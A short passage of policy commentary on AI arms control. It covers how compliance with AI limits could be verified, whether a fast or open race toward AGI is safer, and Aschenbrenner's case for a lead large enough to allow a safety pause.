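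Checking compliance would still be difficult. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that civilian and military AI are often the same, so inspectors would have to examine both economic and military secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. MIRI would set limits at a much earlier stage, on the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where violations are easier to see. Limits on giant training projects need not stop countries from fielding drones with terminal guidance.

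The United States is now fielding existing AI and racing to AGI at full speed, with the 30-day rule for adopting new models and plans for huge government computing centres. Sarah Kreps argues that a fast and open race might be safer, because rivals would spend less time guessing what the other side has. Miles Brundage thinks the speed itself is the danger. Kreps's open race is also hard to imagine, because a decisive advantage would encourage secrecy.

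Aschenbrenner argues for speed because a leader with a comfortable margin could slow down, perhaps for six months, to make its systems safe. He wants a lead of about two years and says a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. With a lead of four months, a six-month pause would put the United States two months behind.
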